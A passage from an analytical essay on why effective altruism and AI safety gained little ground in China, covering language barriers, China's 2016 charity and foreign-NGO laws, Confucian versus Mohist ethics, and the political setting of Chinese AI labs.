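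German members also managed with very little material in German. In 2022, the volunteer translator found almost nothing in German on longtermism, and a search for the word led to two articles in major newspapers that portrayed the idea as unrealistic and potentially dangerous. Members who cared about the long-run future must have learned about it mostly in English. Elite Chinese students could have done the same, and the Chinese reader who replied to Todd expected them to have no problem with English texts. Language is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the two countries. Germany is culturally much closer to Oxford, and German organisers could set up a foundation and talk to the press under their own names, while the Manifund organisers hide theirs.

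Language may have done more to keep Chinese people out of the movement than to keep its ideas out of China. The Czech organiser described how people unconsciously treat fluent English as a sign of intelligence, discount universities outside Britain and the United States, and prefer applicants whom their friends already know. Even with a large discount, going to a conference in Oxford would have cost him more than his monthly disposable income if he had lived on his academic salary alone. A student in Hangzhou would have faced the same obstacles, plus a visa application and a much longer flight.

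The language barrier is lower still inside the labs, where people read English papers and X. Lambert's questions about the future confused even fluent speakers there. These researchers may lack practice in discussing such things in either language. Someone can read English all day for training methods and benchmark scores without wanting to read a long essay about the fate of humanity. Discussing the subject with colleagues in Chinese takes further effort, because *anquan* means both safety and security, and English words like "alignment" come from a debate that most of them have only watched from outside. Better translations would make these conversations easier but wouldn't by themselves make researchers want to have them.

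## How much do China's rules on charities and foreign money explain?

Some people in China want to work on AI safety full-time but can't find anyone to pay them. Nick Corvino met many of them while living in Beijing, and argues in ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* that the field's main obstacle there is money rather than ideology. AI safety can be a very well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington or London, but he writes that in China it is "more of a hobby". He attributes much of the shortage of money to two 2016 laws, one on foreign non-profits and one on domestic charities.

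### The Overseas NGO Law

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, drafted the Overseas NGO Law. The law passed in April 2016 and took effect in January 2017, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. The Ministry of Civil Affairs previously oversaw this field. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) describes the handover as a shift from administrative oversight to a security-oriented approach.

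The law, which ChinaFile publishes in Chinese and English, covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profits set up outside the mainland. They may work in science, education, health and several other fields, but may not finance political or profit-making activities. AI safety research could fit under science.

An overseas non-profit has two legal ways to operate in China. One is to open a representative office, which it can do if it has been active abroad for at least two years. It first needs the consent of a professional supervisory unit, a government department or other official body that then oversees its work. The unit has no deadline for deciding. The non-profit must apply to the police within 30 days of getting consent, with proof of its premises, its funding and its chief representative's clean criminal record. The police then have 60 days to decide.

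The alternative is to run a temporary activity with a Chinese partner for up to a year. The partner must be a state body, an official mass organisation, a public institution such as a university, or a registered social organisation (the Chinese term for a legal non-profit). It obtains the necessary approvals and files the plan with the police at least 15 days before work starts. All the money goes through the partner's bank account, and the partner must keep separate books for it.

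A foreign group can't raise donations on the mainland through either route, and it needs a special exemption to recruit members there. A representative office submits its plans to its supervisory unit every December and an audited report to the police by the end of March. The partners in a temporary activity have 30 days after it ends to report what they did and spent.

The police can search premises, question staff and look into bank accounts. If a foreign non-profit funds people in China without registering or filing, the police can stop the work and confiscate the money. In serious cases they can detain those directly responsible, including Chinese recipients who knew that the funder had done neither, for up to ten days. Funding political activities, or spreading "harmful information" that endangers national security, can lead to 15 days in detention. An organisation that the police shut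 down cannot return for five years.

The law changed who pays for Chinese non-profits. Shawn Shieh, a researcher whom Corvino cites, found that many had received 80–90% of their funding from abroad. In the years after the law, they came to receive that share from Chinese sources.

### The Charity Law

Chinese donors give under the Charity Law, in force since September 2016. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but did not want charities to become an independent political force. The law's definition of charity includes promoting science, so a donor could present AI safety research as a charitable cause. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) explains that a 2023 amendment added a statement that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The amendment took effect in September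 2024.

Before 2016, only a few organisations, generally with close government ties, could ask the public for money. The 2016 law relaxed this by letting any registered non-profit apply for permission after two years of operation. But a group has to register first, which ICNL describes as a complex and cumbersome process. Many groups have needed a supervisory unit, which is hard to find without government connections. A membership association also needs at least 50 individual or 30 institutional members.

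In 2018 the Ministry of Civil Affairs proposed letting some groups, including science and technology associations, register without a separate supervisor. The ministry has left the proposal off its legislative agendas since 2024, including the latest, from June 2026. Unregistered groups are illegal, and under a 2021 notice, companies, financial institutions, media and internet platforms must not associate with them.

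### An illustration: $500,000 for a group in Beijing

Suppose an American foundation wants to give $500,000 to six researchers who have just started an AI safety group in Beijing. The group is not registered, so if the foundation wired the money straight to the group, both sides would be breaking China's Overseas NGO Law. American tax law adds some paperwork, because a private foundation generally has to vet a foreign group that is not the equivalent of a US charity and report on how it spends the grant.

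The foundation could open a **representative office** in Beijing if it found a supervisory unit. The plan would probably stall at this step, because an official would have to take responsibility for an unfamiliar American funder with an interest in a strategic technology, and would gain little by agreeing. Even if an official agreed, the foundation would need premises, a qualified accountant and a yearly audit to make a single grant. The six researchers would still have to register, because foreign non-profits may not fund unregistered groups.

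**A temporary activity.** The unregistered group cannot act as the Chinese partner, but a registered science association could. The association would receive the $500,000, deal with the police and be responsible for the results. This could work well for a conference but is a poor way to pay salaries, because the permission lasts a year at most and the partner then has to file again. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI ran for three years.

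Chinese universities are public institutions, so they qualify as partners. A university is probably the foundation's best chance, but it would hold the money. The six would have to join it as staff or students, or work on a project under one of its professors. The law also leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities to separate state regulations, so the foundation could support an American university that already works with Tsinghua, as long as the arrangement was not a disguised way of funding activities in China. That would pay for joint research but do little for a new independent group.

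**A contract with a company.** Even if the six registered as a business, the foundation could not legally commission a report from them. Companies are not on the list of permitted partners, and the law forbids unregistered foreign non-profits to fund work in China or "entrust" it to anyone. ICNL counts groups registered as businesses among those that cannot legally receive foreign funding. But the law applies only to non-profits, so it would not cover a foreign software company that wanted its model tested. The group could sell that company an evaluation more easily than it could accept a charity's money for the same work.

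The foundation could fund a sister organisation in Hong Kong, where the Overseas NGO Law does not apply. But the law treats Hong Kong groups as overseas ones, so sending the money on to Beijing would bring back all the earlier problems. The plan works if the researchers are willing to move to Hong Kong. They would be subject to its national security laws of 2020 and 2024, which cover collusion with foreign powers and external interference.

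So the foundation can probably fund Chinese AI safety research, but it would struggle to create the independent group it wanted.

### How groups adapt

Many Chinese groups have avoided these problems by registering as businesses or attaching themselves to a university. Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, which usually means a business with a social purpose. A business needs no supervisory unit and can charge for its work, but it depends on customers, investors, or Chinese donors willing to support something other than a registered charity. Concordia has bases in Beijing and Singapore, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Singapore office can help an organisation work with foreigners, though Concordia's reasons for having one are not public.

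Some kinds of AI safety work have paying customers in China. A company that wants to launch an AI product publicly there first has to get onto a government list, which has more than 6,000 approved companies. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who offer to handle the filing, and more formal firms that sell safety as a service. Their clients need to satisfy a regulator, so they have much less reason to pay for research on whether a future superintelligence would obey anyone. In the West, donors paid for that research.

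The anonymous organisers on Manifund rely mostly on wealthy Chinese donors. They have not registered a public charity under their own names, so they avoid the paperwork and some of the attention. The detention rule alone would make anyone on the mainland hesitate to accept foreign donations publicly. But anonymity makes it hard for strangers to trust the organisers, which may be one reason their public appeal has raised so little.

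### Caution in America

American politics also discourages funders, because a grant to a Chinese group is much harder to defend than a meeting with one. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell 2026) reports that, around the same time, the Trump administration was considering new disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models.

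A foundation that paid salaries in Beijing might have to explain to Congress why it was helping a rival. It could reply that safer Chinese models benefit everyone, but safety research can also make models more useful, as Christiano's work on human preferences did. Funders close to effective altruism would find such questions especially awkward, since the White House was already attacking the movement by name.

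It is impossible to say how often such worries have stopped a grant, because foundations rarely announce grants they decide against. The movement had also been cautious about China for its own reasons since at least 2018. A bolder American funder would still need Beijing's permission. Corvino thinks the government would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks.

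### Chinese money

China has plenty of rich people who could replace foreign donors. Forbes counts 539 billionaires there, worth $2.2 trillion, and 989 in the United States, worth $8.4 trillion. American billionaires have about four times as much wealth in total, but Americans gave about 27 times as much to charity in 2023 ($557 billion, against roughly $21 billion in China).

Chinese donations also come mostly from companies, which supplied 77% of the total, while individuals supplied 22%. In the United States, individuals gave 67% and companies 7%. AI safety in the West depended heavily on a few individuals, such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, who could spend their own money on an idea that most people found strange. A company has to justify its donations to more people, and a school or hospital is easier to justify than AI safety. Rich individuals in China choose similar causes, and 70% of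 the country's largest philanthropists gave to education.

Technology companies play a large part in Chinese charity. The three biggest online donation platforms belong to Tencent, Ant and Alibaba, and in 2022 the government certified platforms from ByteDance and Xiaomi. Alibaba and ByteDance own two of the six developers compared here, Qwen and Seed, so the owners of both help other people donate, but running a donation platform doesn't require them to take an interest in AI risk.

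Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan, or about $2 billion, to scientific research in 2023. Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety, so Chinese donors already give at least three times as much to science as Western ones give to AI safety. One per cent of the Chinese science donations would pay for 40 grants like the one in the illustration. EconoTimes points out that nobody has published how much of the money reaches AI safety. The subject has begun to attract attention. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* listed AI safety funding among its topics on 15 October 2026, ten days after Corvino's essay was published.

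For now, the largest institutions working on AI safety in China are state bodies or have state backing. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI also develop models, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a large government think tank. In all of them, safety competes with other work for money and staff. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people who already had jobs at such institutions.

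Corvino thinks this arrangement leaves young researchers who have strange ideas with fewer places to pursue them, because state institutions are more hierarchical and put more weight on credentials. When he became interested in AI safety in 2019, many ideas that are now fairly mainstream sounded like science fiction, but a small American non-profit could pay a young researcher to work on one for years before the government or a leading lab thought it mattered.

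### How much the laws explain

Neither law explains why the movement was absent from China before 2016. Foreign donors were supporting many Chinese non-profits in the movement's first decade. Human rights and environmental groups had found ways to work in the country, while effective altruists had hardly tried.

But the movement had little money for AI at that stage. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for only about two years when the Overseas NGO Law took effect, and its grant to OpenAI came less than three months later. None of the four Chinese start-ups in the comparison existed yet. The law was therefore in place before the movement's later, richer phase, and it made that phase very hard to repeat in China.

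Charity law has less to do with the labs themselves. OpenAI was a non-profit when it took Open Philanthropy's money, but all six Chinese developers are companies or parts of companies. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried backed Anthropic as investors, and neither of the 2016 laws covers buying shares. Rules on foreign investment do cover it, and since 2025 the United States has restricted its citizens' investments in Chinese AI. A Chinese investor would face neither obstacle. Charity law can't explain why no wealthy Chinese believer in AI risk has funded a lab and asked for a seat on its board.

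The laws also mainly restrict organisations. They can stop a foreign charity from recruiting members in Shanghai or paying someone there to run a career advice service, but an engineer at Moonshot can still read a paper about alignment and discuss it with colleagues over lunch. Fear of the authorities does deter people from more than the law's wording prohibits, as the student group in Shanghai found. However, visitors to the labs heard little to suggest that people there wanted to discuss human extinction and were held back only by a lack of funding.

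Research on frontier AI safety has meanwhile grown quickly under the same laws. Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 main research groups it identified, 20 were at universities, where the hypothetical $500,000 would most likely have ended up too. The rules seem to have pushed the work into established institutions without stopping it.

Corvino is probably right that more people would work on AI safety in China if someone paid them. But by his own account, one or two committed billionaires could finance a sizeable field, and the Charity Law allows donors to support university science. They would have less freedom than Moskovitz to fund an outspoken independent group. That limit may put some off, but it doesn't explain why so few seem to have wanted to try.

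## Do Chinese moral traditions leave less room for effective altruism?

Chinese donors may also have moral reasons to prefer other causes. Effective altruists argue that people should give the welfare of strangers, and often of people not yet born, the same weight as that of their own family. In Confucian ethics, which has shaped Chinese ideas about family and government for over two thousand years, concern begins with parents and children and weakens with distance. A donor who thinks this way would pay for a nephew's schooling before buying malaria nets for a village in Malawi, and might think it rather cold to do the opposite.

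Many effective altruists would also help the nephew first. But they tend to explain this as a human weakness, or as practical because relatives know one another's needs. For a Confucian, helping the nephew first is part of being a good person. This difference is the best reason to expect effective altruism to struggle in China, because Singer's argument about the drowning child depends on distance making no moral difference.

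### Mencius against Mozi

Chinese philosophers were already arguing about impartial concern for others in the fourth century BCE. A few generations earlier, Mozi had taught that people should practise *jian'ai* (兼爱), often translated as "universal love" or "impartial care". The philosopher Chris Fraser, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*, prefers "inclusive care", because the Mohists usually meant a dispassionate concern for other people's welfare rather than affection.

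Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, condemned the doctrine. In James Legge's translation on the Chinese Text Project, Mencius complains that the whole country follows either Mozi or Yang Zhu, who taught "each one for himself". He says that Yang's followers do not acknowledge their ruler and Mozi's do not acknowledge their father, which puts them "in the state of a beast".

The philosophy podcast This Is the Way considers two interpretations of this insult. Mencius may have meant that Mohists would treat their fathers like anyone else, or that they lacked the special attitude a son should have, however well they behaved. The charge about attitude is harder to answer, since a Mohist can't refute it by pointing to good behaviour.

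Mencius's second argument was aimed at a Mohist called Yi Zhi, who had buried his parents lavishly even though Mozi wanted plain funerals. Yi Zhi explained that care should have no distinctions, although people should begin with their parents when they act on it. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really felt the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for his brother's son. He said that Heaven gives living things a single source and that Yi Zhi had given them two. Mencius didn't explain what the two sources were, but on one interpretation they were human nature, which gave Yi Zhi his feelings, and a doctrine, which gave him his principles. An effective altruist is in much the same position if they pay for a child's piano lessons while believing that the money could have saved a stranger.

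### The Mohist replies

Mozi's followers answer several objections in *Universal Love III*, one of three essays on the subject in the *Mozi*. They begin by listing the great harms of their time, such as wars between states, feuds between clans, and the oppression of the weak. They argue that all of these come from partiality, because nobody would attack another state if he regarded it as his own.

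They then describe a man who is about to go to war and must leave his parents, wife and children with one of two friends. One believes in looking after other people's families as he would his own. The other thinks this is impossible, and lets his friends go hungry and unburied. The Mohists say everybody would choose the impartial friend, even people who claim to reject impartial care. They repeat the exercise with two rulers during an epidemic.

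The example is unfair to Confucians because it offers only a choice between equal care and complete neglect, which Fraser calls a false dilemma. A decent Confucian would feed his own children first and then feed his friend's children too.

They answer the charge about fathers by arguing that a good son wants other people to treat his parents well, and that the surest way to achieve this is to treat other people's parents well first, since people tend to repay kindness. *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue* discusses one reason this might not satisfy a Confucian, which is that filial piety involves more than benefiting parents or avoiding harm to them. A son could arrange excellent care for his father through other people's gratitude and still be a poor son.

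The appeal to gratitude also can't justify helping everyone effective altruists want to help. A child in Malawi saved by a stranger's donation will never meet the donor's parents, and people born in a thousand years can't repay anyone alive now. To justify helping them, a Mohist would have to rely on the claim that everyone's welfare matters equally, which Mencius rejected.

### A Chinese forerunner

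Historians of philosophy often call Mozi an early consequentialist, meaning someone who judges conduct by its results. The Mohists asked whether a custom made the poor richer, increased the population and brought order to society. They condemned long mourning and expensive burials for failing this test, even though respectable people had always practised them. Fraser describes Mohist ethics as the world's earliest form of consequentialism. Unlike Jeremy Bentham's later utilitarianism, it promoted several public goods instead of individual happiness, and judged general practices more than single acts.

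The label is open to dispute. *Is Mohism Really Li-Promotionalism?* questions the usual view that the Mohists wanted above all to promote *li*, or benefit. Its supporters rely on passages such as the Mohist advice to try out a teaching as government policy and see whether it benefits the people. They also cite a very short line that appears to equate righteousness with benefit.

The similarities to effective altruism are still striking. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, listed more than a dozen in *Mohism, Ruism, and Effective Altruism*, though he warned that he was no expert and spoke no Chinese. Mozi reasoned that ten murders are ten times as bad as one. He granted that music sounded beautiful but condemned court performances because the money could have fed and clothed people, much as an effective altruist might object to a donation to an opera house. He also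 told a follower to find out what a country most needed and concentrate on that, which Kokotajlo sees as an early form of cause prioritisation.

The Mohists also had an organisation whose members trained together and contributed money, and whose leaders might then find them posts in government or the army. According to a later and unsympathetic account, some wore rough clothes and worked themselves to exhaustion. Unlike effective altruists, the Mohists ran militias that defended besieged cities, and they wanted everyone to take their moral standards from their superiors. Kokotajlo points out that effective altruists usually respond to moral disagreement with toleration.

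In practice the Mohists also asked for less than their principle suggests, and their ordinary conduct might have looked quite Confucian. Fraser finds that their examples mostly involve looking after relatives, helping neighbours in need, supporting people without family, and leaving everyone else in peace. Later Mohists said that equal care did not require equal treatment, which was roughly Yi Zhi's position.

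Mencius complained that Mozi's teachings filled the country. He was probably exaggerating, but the complaint shows that impartial care was a familiar idea in ancient China. Most of Mozi's other early critics objected less to impartial care than to his views on music and funerals. Confucianism later became the empire's official teaching and organised Mohism disappeared, so Mencius's hostility influenced later generations much more than his own.

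### "Foreign and repulsive"

The modern version of the argument, which draws little on Mencius, appears in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an April 2023 post by the pseudonymous LessWrong user Lao Mein. Lao Mein wrote that the concept of effective altruism was in many ways "foreign and repulsive to the Chinese mindset", and described Chinese acquaintances who found it childishly naive when an American said he went to college to change the world. In the comments, Lao Mein extended the point to volunteering, arguing that someone whose time was worth anything would not give it away, although working extra hard at a job earned respect.

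Lao Mein had similar objections to donating. Many Chinese people remembered living on much less only a few years earlier, so they had little sympathy for the poor. Lao Mein had lived comfortably enough on $12,000 a year and saw no reason to give hard-earned money to people better off than that. This is a reasonable objection to some domestic charities, but it doesn't apply to the charities GiveWell recommends, whose beneficiaries usually live on far less than $12,000 a year.

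A month later, in *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China and recommended that AI safety dissociate itself from it. Some effective altruists wanted to hire only safety researchers who promised never to work on making AI more capable, and Lao Mein wrote that Chinese researchers found this extremely repugnant. Almost nobody in China would pay for safety work, so such a promise would have ruled out most jobs in AI.

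All this is one person's testimony. Lao Mein offered no survey or other evidence for it, and a commenter complained about the lack of evidence. Lao Mein later planned a longer post, with many citations, on why altruism was a bad match for China.

Others who knew China disagreed. The reader whose magazine interview on AI safety had drawn a large audience knew many young Chinese people who believed in equality and altruism, and told Lao Mein that most people in the West don't think about such things either. Another commenter, who described long experience of China, blamed the movement's weakness there on a lack of resources, saying that about ten people had been trying to build it for a few years and needed much more help.

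A third participant would have expected Chinese people to be receptive to altruism. Schools and the media praise Lei Feng, a soldier whom the Party has promoted since the 1960s as a model of selfless service. Under an old Confucian ideal, officials should also worry before the people do and enjoy themselves only after the people are happy. Lao Mein replied that this was part of the problem, because children hear from teachers and the government that good people volunteer, and then their parents and teachers privately tell them that it is all an act.

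If Lao Mein is right about that, the suspicion of altruism is more a reaction to recent propaganda than a product of Confucian teaching. Someone else in the discussion thought that most Chinese families could remember being duped by sophisticated people who claimed to be morally superior. These families probably had nothing against altruists who didn't claim status for it. Effective altruism would still be at a disadvantage, since it has altruism in its name and its best-known donor went to prison for fraud.

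One commenter in the discussion cited an article about bystanders in China who do not help accident victims, and thought a Chinese audience would sympathise with the bystanders. Singer's Western audiences, by contrast, insist that they would have helped. But the article attributed the bystanders' behaviour largely to fear of being blamed for the accident. A person can be afraid to help a stranger while believing that someone ought to, so the story is weak evidence about moral beliefs.

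The best defence of Mencius in the thread came from a reader who rejected Singer's whole framework and gave no sign of being Chinese. This reader believed that our moral duties are limited and that we owe them first to the people nearest to us, but had never seen anyone argue properly for that view.

### What people give

Donation figures fit Lao Mein's account better than the dissenters'. Corvino's figures for 2023 imply that individuals in China gave about $4.6 billion, or roughly $3 a person, while Americans gave about $373 billion, or roughly $1,100 a person. American output per person is only six or seven times China's, so average incomes can't account for the difference.

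China's restrictions on fundraising account for some of the gap between Chinese and American giving. Past scandals or a general distrust of charities could reduce donations just as indifference would. American donations also include money that people give to their own churches, which has little to do with impartial concern for strangers.

Charity statistics leave out money that people send to relatives, which is where much of the giving would go in a society where people feel stronger duties to those closest to them. A Chinese engineer who pays for her grandfather's operation and a cousin's university fees adds nothing to the national total. Volunteering figures for China would be even harder to interpret, because researchers would have to separate people who chose to help from those whose school or employer expected it.

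Individuals in China give very little to charity, and graded concern may be one reason. It would explain the weakness of GiveWell's kind of giving in China better than it would explain why people in the labs don't talk about AI risk. Mencius would easily have seen what was wrong with human extinction, since it would kill everyone's parents and children, and he considered having no descendants the worst way to fail one's parents. An engineer who cares only about her own family still has a strong reason to worry about a technology that might kill everyone.

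Lao Mein's own account makes the same distinction between AI safety and altruism. Lao Mein wrote that AI safety was not even a weird idea in China and that people were generally receptive to it, but that the altruism put them off.

### What the traditions suggest about AI

Confucian ethics can also offer its own way of thinking about AI. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot for a widow whose son works in another city. Someone who cared only about results would ask whether she was less lonely and took her medicine. A Confucian would also ask about the son. If he stops calling because the chatbot does it for him, he no longer practises the virtue that makes him a good son, even if his mother is content. Loy's point about filial piety applies here almost unchanged.

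A developer who took this seriously would build a different product. The chatbot might remind the son to call his family on Sundays, and the company would treat a fall in family phone calls as a fault even if its users were happy. A tutor program built around Confucian self-cultivation, the lifelong effort to become a better person, would refuse to write a student's essay, because the work of writing it is supposed to change the student.

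Confucian roles also involve duties on both sides. A ruler should be benevolent and a minister loyal, and loyalty includes telling the ruler when he is wrong. A developer who gave a capable AI system the role of a minister would train it to object openly to bad instructions but never to seize power. Many Western safety researchers want something similar, usually because a system might have the wrong goals, whereas a Confucian would justify it by what rulers and ministers owe each other.

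The ideal of harmony is harder to turn into instructions for an engineer. It might suggest that people and intelligent machines should learn to live together, and that treating the machines as enemies would make conflict more likely. But Mencius also gives Confucians a reason for alarm. He thought morality grows out of feelings people are born with, such as the distress anyone feels on seeing a baby about to fall into a well, and a machine has no such feelings unless somebody manages to build them in.

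Daoism is at least as flexible. *Ethical Roots of Chinese AI*, a post on the EA Forum, lists *wu-wei* (non-action), *ziran* (spontaneity) and the balance of yin and yang among the ideas that could encourage a balance between technology and the needs of society. That suggestion would be hard to test. A developer could cite non-action as a reason to leave a job to people, and a company could cite it to argue against regulation.

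Buddhism teaches compassion towards all beings that can suffer, so in some ways it is closer to effective altruism than Confucianism is. It gives a reason to care about farmed animals, and a Buddhist developer might want to know whether a model could suffer before running millions of copies of it. Yet participants in the LessWrong threads expected Chinese people to have no interest in rights for AI. Lao Mein also thought it would be far easier to win support in China for uploading human minds to computers than for ending factory farming. If they were right, Buddhism has shaped modern Chinese attitudes less than a reader of its scriptures might expect.

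### Does tradition explain the labs?

There is no well-known case of a researcher at the six Chinese developers defending a technical decision by appeal to Confucius, Laozi or the Buddha. The researcher who answered one of Lambert's philosophical questions cited Dan Wang, a contemporary writer. The word "Confucian" came from a visitor, Kevin Xu, who used it to describe the division of roles between the labs and the state. People can absorb a moral outlook from their families without quoting anybody, but it is hard to distinguish an engineer who has absorbed Confucian values this way from one who is simply busy, ambitious and fond of her parents, as many engineers in California are.

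Western engineers are not generally impartial consequentialists either. Most people raised with Christianity or Western liberalism also look after their own children first. Even at Anthropic, only about 30 people signed up for the effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Effective altruism got into the Western labs because a small number of unusual people had money and knew one another, and the morality of the average American had little to do with it. China could have produced such a group without any change in the morality of the average Chinese person.

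Explaining the outcome by tradition also doesn't tell us much, because tradition could have explained the opposite outcome equally well. Commentators can cite Mencius to explain why effective altruism did not flourish in Hangzhou, but if it had, they would probably have traced its success to Mozi, whom Todd suggested quoting to Chinese readers in 2018. They could also have cited Lei Feng and the Confucian official who worries before everyone else.

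A tradition more than two thousand years old also cannot easily explain why Chinese research on AI safety grew so quickly after 2023. The researchers in the new groups had grown up with the same classics and the same kinds of parents and schools as everyone else. Universities and state institutes were willing to employ them without requiring them to adopt effective altruism.

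## Do Chinese labs leave questions about AI's future to the state?

Afra Wang and Kevin Xu, who both went on the 2026 lab visits, attribute the researchers' silence about AI's dangers to the political system they work in. In their view, people at Chinese labs rarely discuss how AI will affect society because they see that as the government's job, or because nothing they said would make a difference.

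### The unwritten contract

Wang argues in *Mandate of AI* that every society decides who may define the future long before it decides who will build it. In Silicon Valley, industry leaders have taken on that role. In China, the state defines the future, and the AI industry is one of its instruments. Wang calls this arrangement a social contract, though it is unwritten. It leaves the hardest questions to the state and the academic institutions the state funds. Those questions include what happens to people who lose their jobs to AI, whether AI will make society more unequal, and what will give human life meaning.

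Wang draws partly on official plans, which already cover AI's effect on work, and partly on what people told the visitors. Robotics founders, for example, said they hoped their machines would solve the labour shortage, which the government also wants them to do.

Xu gives a more practical reason in his newsletter, Interconnected. The researchers he met agreed that AI should not do bad things, but thought their government could and should make sure of that. Xu thinks ordinary researchers in China lack outlets comparable to those in the West, and asks why they would spend time and energy on worries they can't act on.

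If Wang is right, researchers would consider these questions somebody else's responsibility even if they could influence the answers, whereas if Xu is right, they might take an interest as soon as somebody important asked for their opinion. The visitors could not tell which was true, because a researcher would probably have given the same short answer in either case.

Neither of them claims that officials run the labs. Nathan Lambert, who was on the same trip, heard no hint that top levels of government influenced technical decisions about the models. One founder told the group that his company had to buy Huawei chips but did not use them.

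Scientists also influence what the state wants. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab and a fellow at GovAI, gives several examples in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. In April 2025, Professor Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng thinks an AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to what it finds. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised to explore routes to AGI, in wording that closely resembled what leading scientists had been saying in 2024 and 2025. But these scientists were senior professors and heads of institutes, while Xu was writing about researchers in their twenties.

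### Lambert's correction

Lambert originally wrote that the researchers' answers showed "extreme humility" and that they did not want to comment on issues they knew little about. In a correction on 7 May, he instead attributed the answers to their upbringing and the system that educated them. He added in a note that humility could still play a part, but that the researchers were successful in the system and adept at navigating it.

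Lambert's original wording implied that few people in the labs were worried, but the corrected wording leaves open how many are. A researcher who says nothing about AI and unemployment out of humility probably has no firm opinion, while one who has learned to navigate the system may have a very firm opinion and keep it private.

Wang objects that explaining the silence by a Chinese engineering temperament is "culturally essentialist", meaning that it treats behaviour as part of a people's nature. If schools and politics are responsible instead, researchers could become more outspoken within a few years. Someone could test this by asking Chinese-educated researchers at American labs the same questions. If they discussed AI risk as freely as their colleagues do, temperament would explain very little.

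Some readers of Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, preferred the original explanation. One wrote that Chinese people tend not to speak boldly on subjects outside their expertise, and called this a humble virtue. Another explanation in the discussion was that Chinese universities offer much less general education than American ones, so engineers leave social and ethical questions not to the Party but to scholars in other fields, who write about them a great deal.

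### The price of speaking out

Chinese technology executives learned from Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, how risky public criticism could be. In a speech in Shanghai in October 2020, he accused regulators of stifling innovation and said that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality. Less than two weeks later, the authorities stopped the initial public offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which would have been the largest in history. Ma then largely disappeared from public view.

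The authorities went on to discipline much of the industry. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. That July they began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it sold shares in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects. The campaign eased during 2022. The government had motives besides punishing a speech, such as concern about monopolies, risky lending and the handling of personal data. Still, an executive could easily have decided it was safer not to voice opinions about society in public.

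Alibaba and ByteDance were operating during the campaign, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist, and many of the researchers the visitors met were still at school or university. Wang, Xu and Lambert don't mention the campaign in their accounts of the trip. It may have made founders and investors more careful about what their companies say, but nobody has shown that it affects what young researchers think about AI.

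These researchers had a more recent example in Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, which Chinese regulators blocked as the trip began. Manus makes AI agents and had tried to play down its Chinese origins by setting up in Singapore. The state was also becoming an owner, as China's national chip investment fund led a funding round that valued DeepSeek at about $50 billion. It was the fund's first investment in a company that builds large models.

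All this gives people at the labs good reason to avoid criticising government policy. It is less clear why this would stop them from saying that AI might be dangerous, since senior Chinese scientists had already said so in public.

### Students and scarce chips

The labs told Xu that they like to hire students because the field changes too fast for experience to matter much. Universities have too few chips for ambitious experiments, so professors are happy to let their students work at companies. These students depend on the company for computing power, on the professor for a degree, and on both for permission to publish. Arguing about human extinction is unlikely to help them get any of these, and a student who plans to leave within a year or two has little reason to question the company's strategy.

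A young researcher also has less to gain from becoming a public thinker. Lambert writes in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that China has no equivalent of the American podcasts that turn scientists into stars. One of his readers disagreed and recommended the interviewer Zhang Xiaojun.

The shortage of chips leaves less room for work that does not improve the product. When the visitors told one group of researchers roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, the group was astonished. Some labs said they used three chips for research for every two they used for training. Others were under more pressure from customers. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Qwen, said that delivering what Alibaba had promised took up the vast majority of his team's computing power, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation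 of 2026* (2026). A safety team at either kind of lab would have to compete for chips with people trying to keep the company from falling behind its rivals.

Scarcity can also make superintelligence look like an American problem, as it did to the technicians at Moonshot. That view became harder to hold during 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, writes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model shocked Silicon Valley by showing how close Chinese open models had come to the American frontier.

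In any case, people don't need chips to worry about AI. Yudkowsky and his readers did so for years with hardly any.

### A different picture of AGI

Qian finds that Chinese scientists and founders more often describe AGI as a machine that has to learn by acting in the physical world, while the usual Western account relies on recursive self-improvement in software.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, says engineers could do this by first building a "brain" that can handle language and images and has a model of how the world behaves, then giving it hands and feet. The system would predict the result of an action, take the action, and use what happened to correct itself. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that a system can't keep improving on a fixed stock of data, because the data contain only what people have already expressed. He says it needs new experience from the physical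 world, and he expects that with enough of it, AI will improve itself beyond what its original training made possible.

The physical world makes this loop slower. A program that writes software can run thousands of experiments overnight, but a robot learning to fold laundry has to pick up real shirts, and speeding up its learning requires building more robots. Qian expects the Chinese version of self-improvement to take much longer than the months that many American executives talk about.

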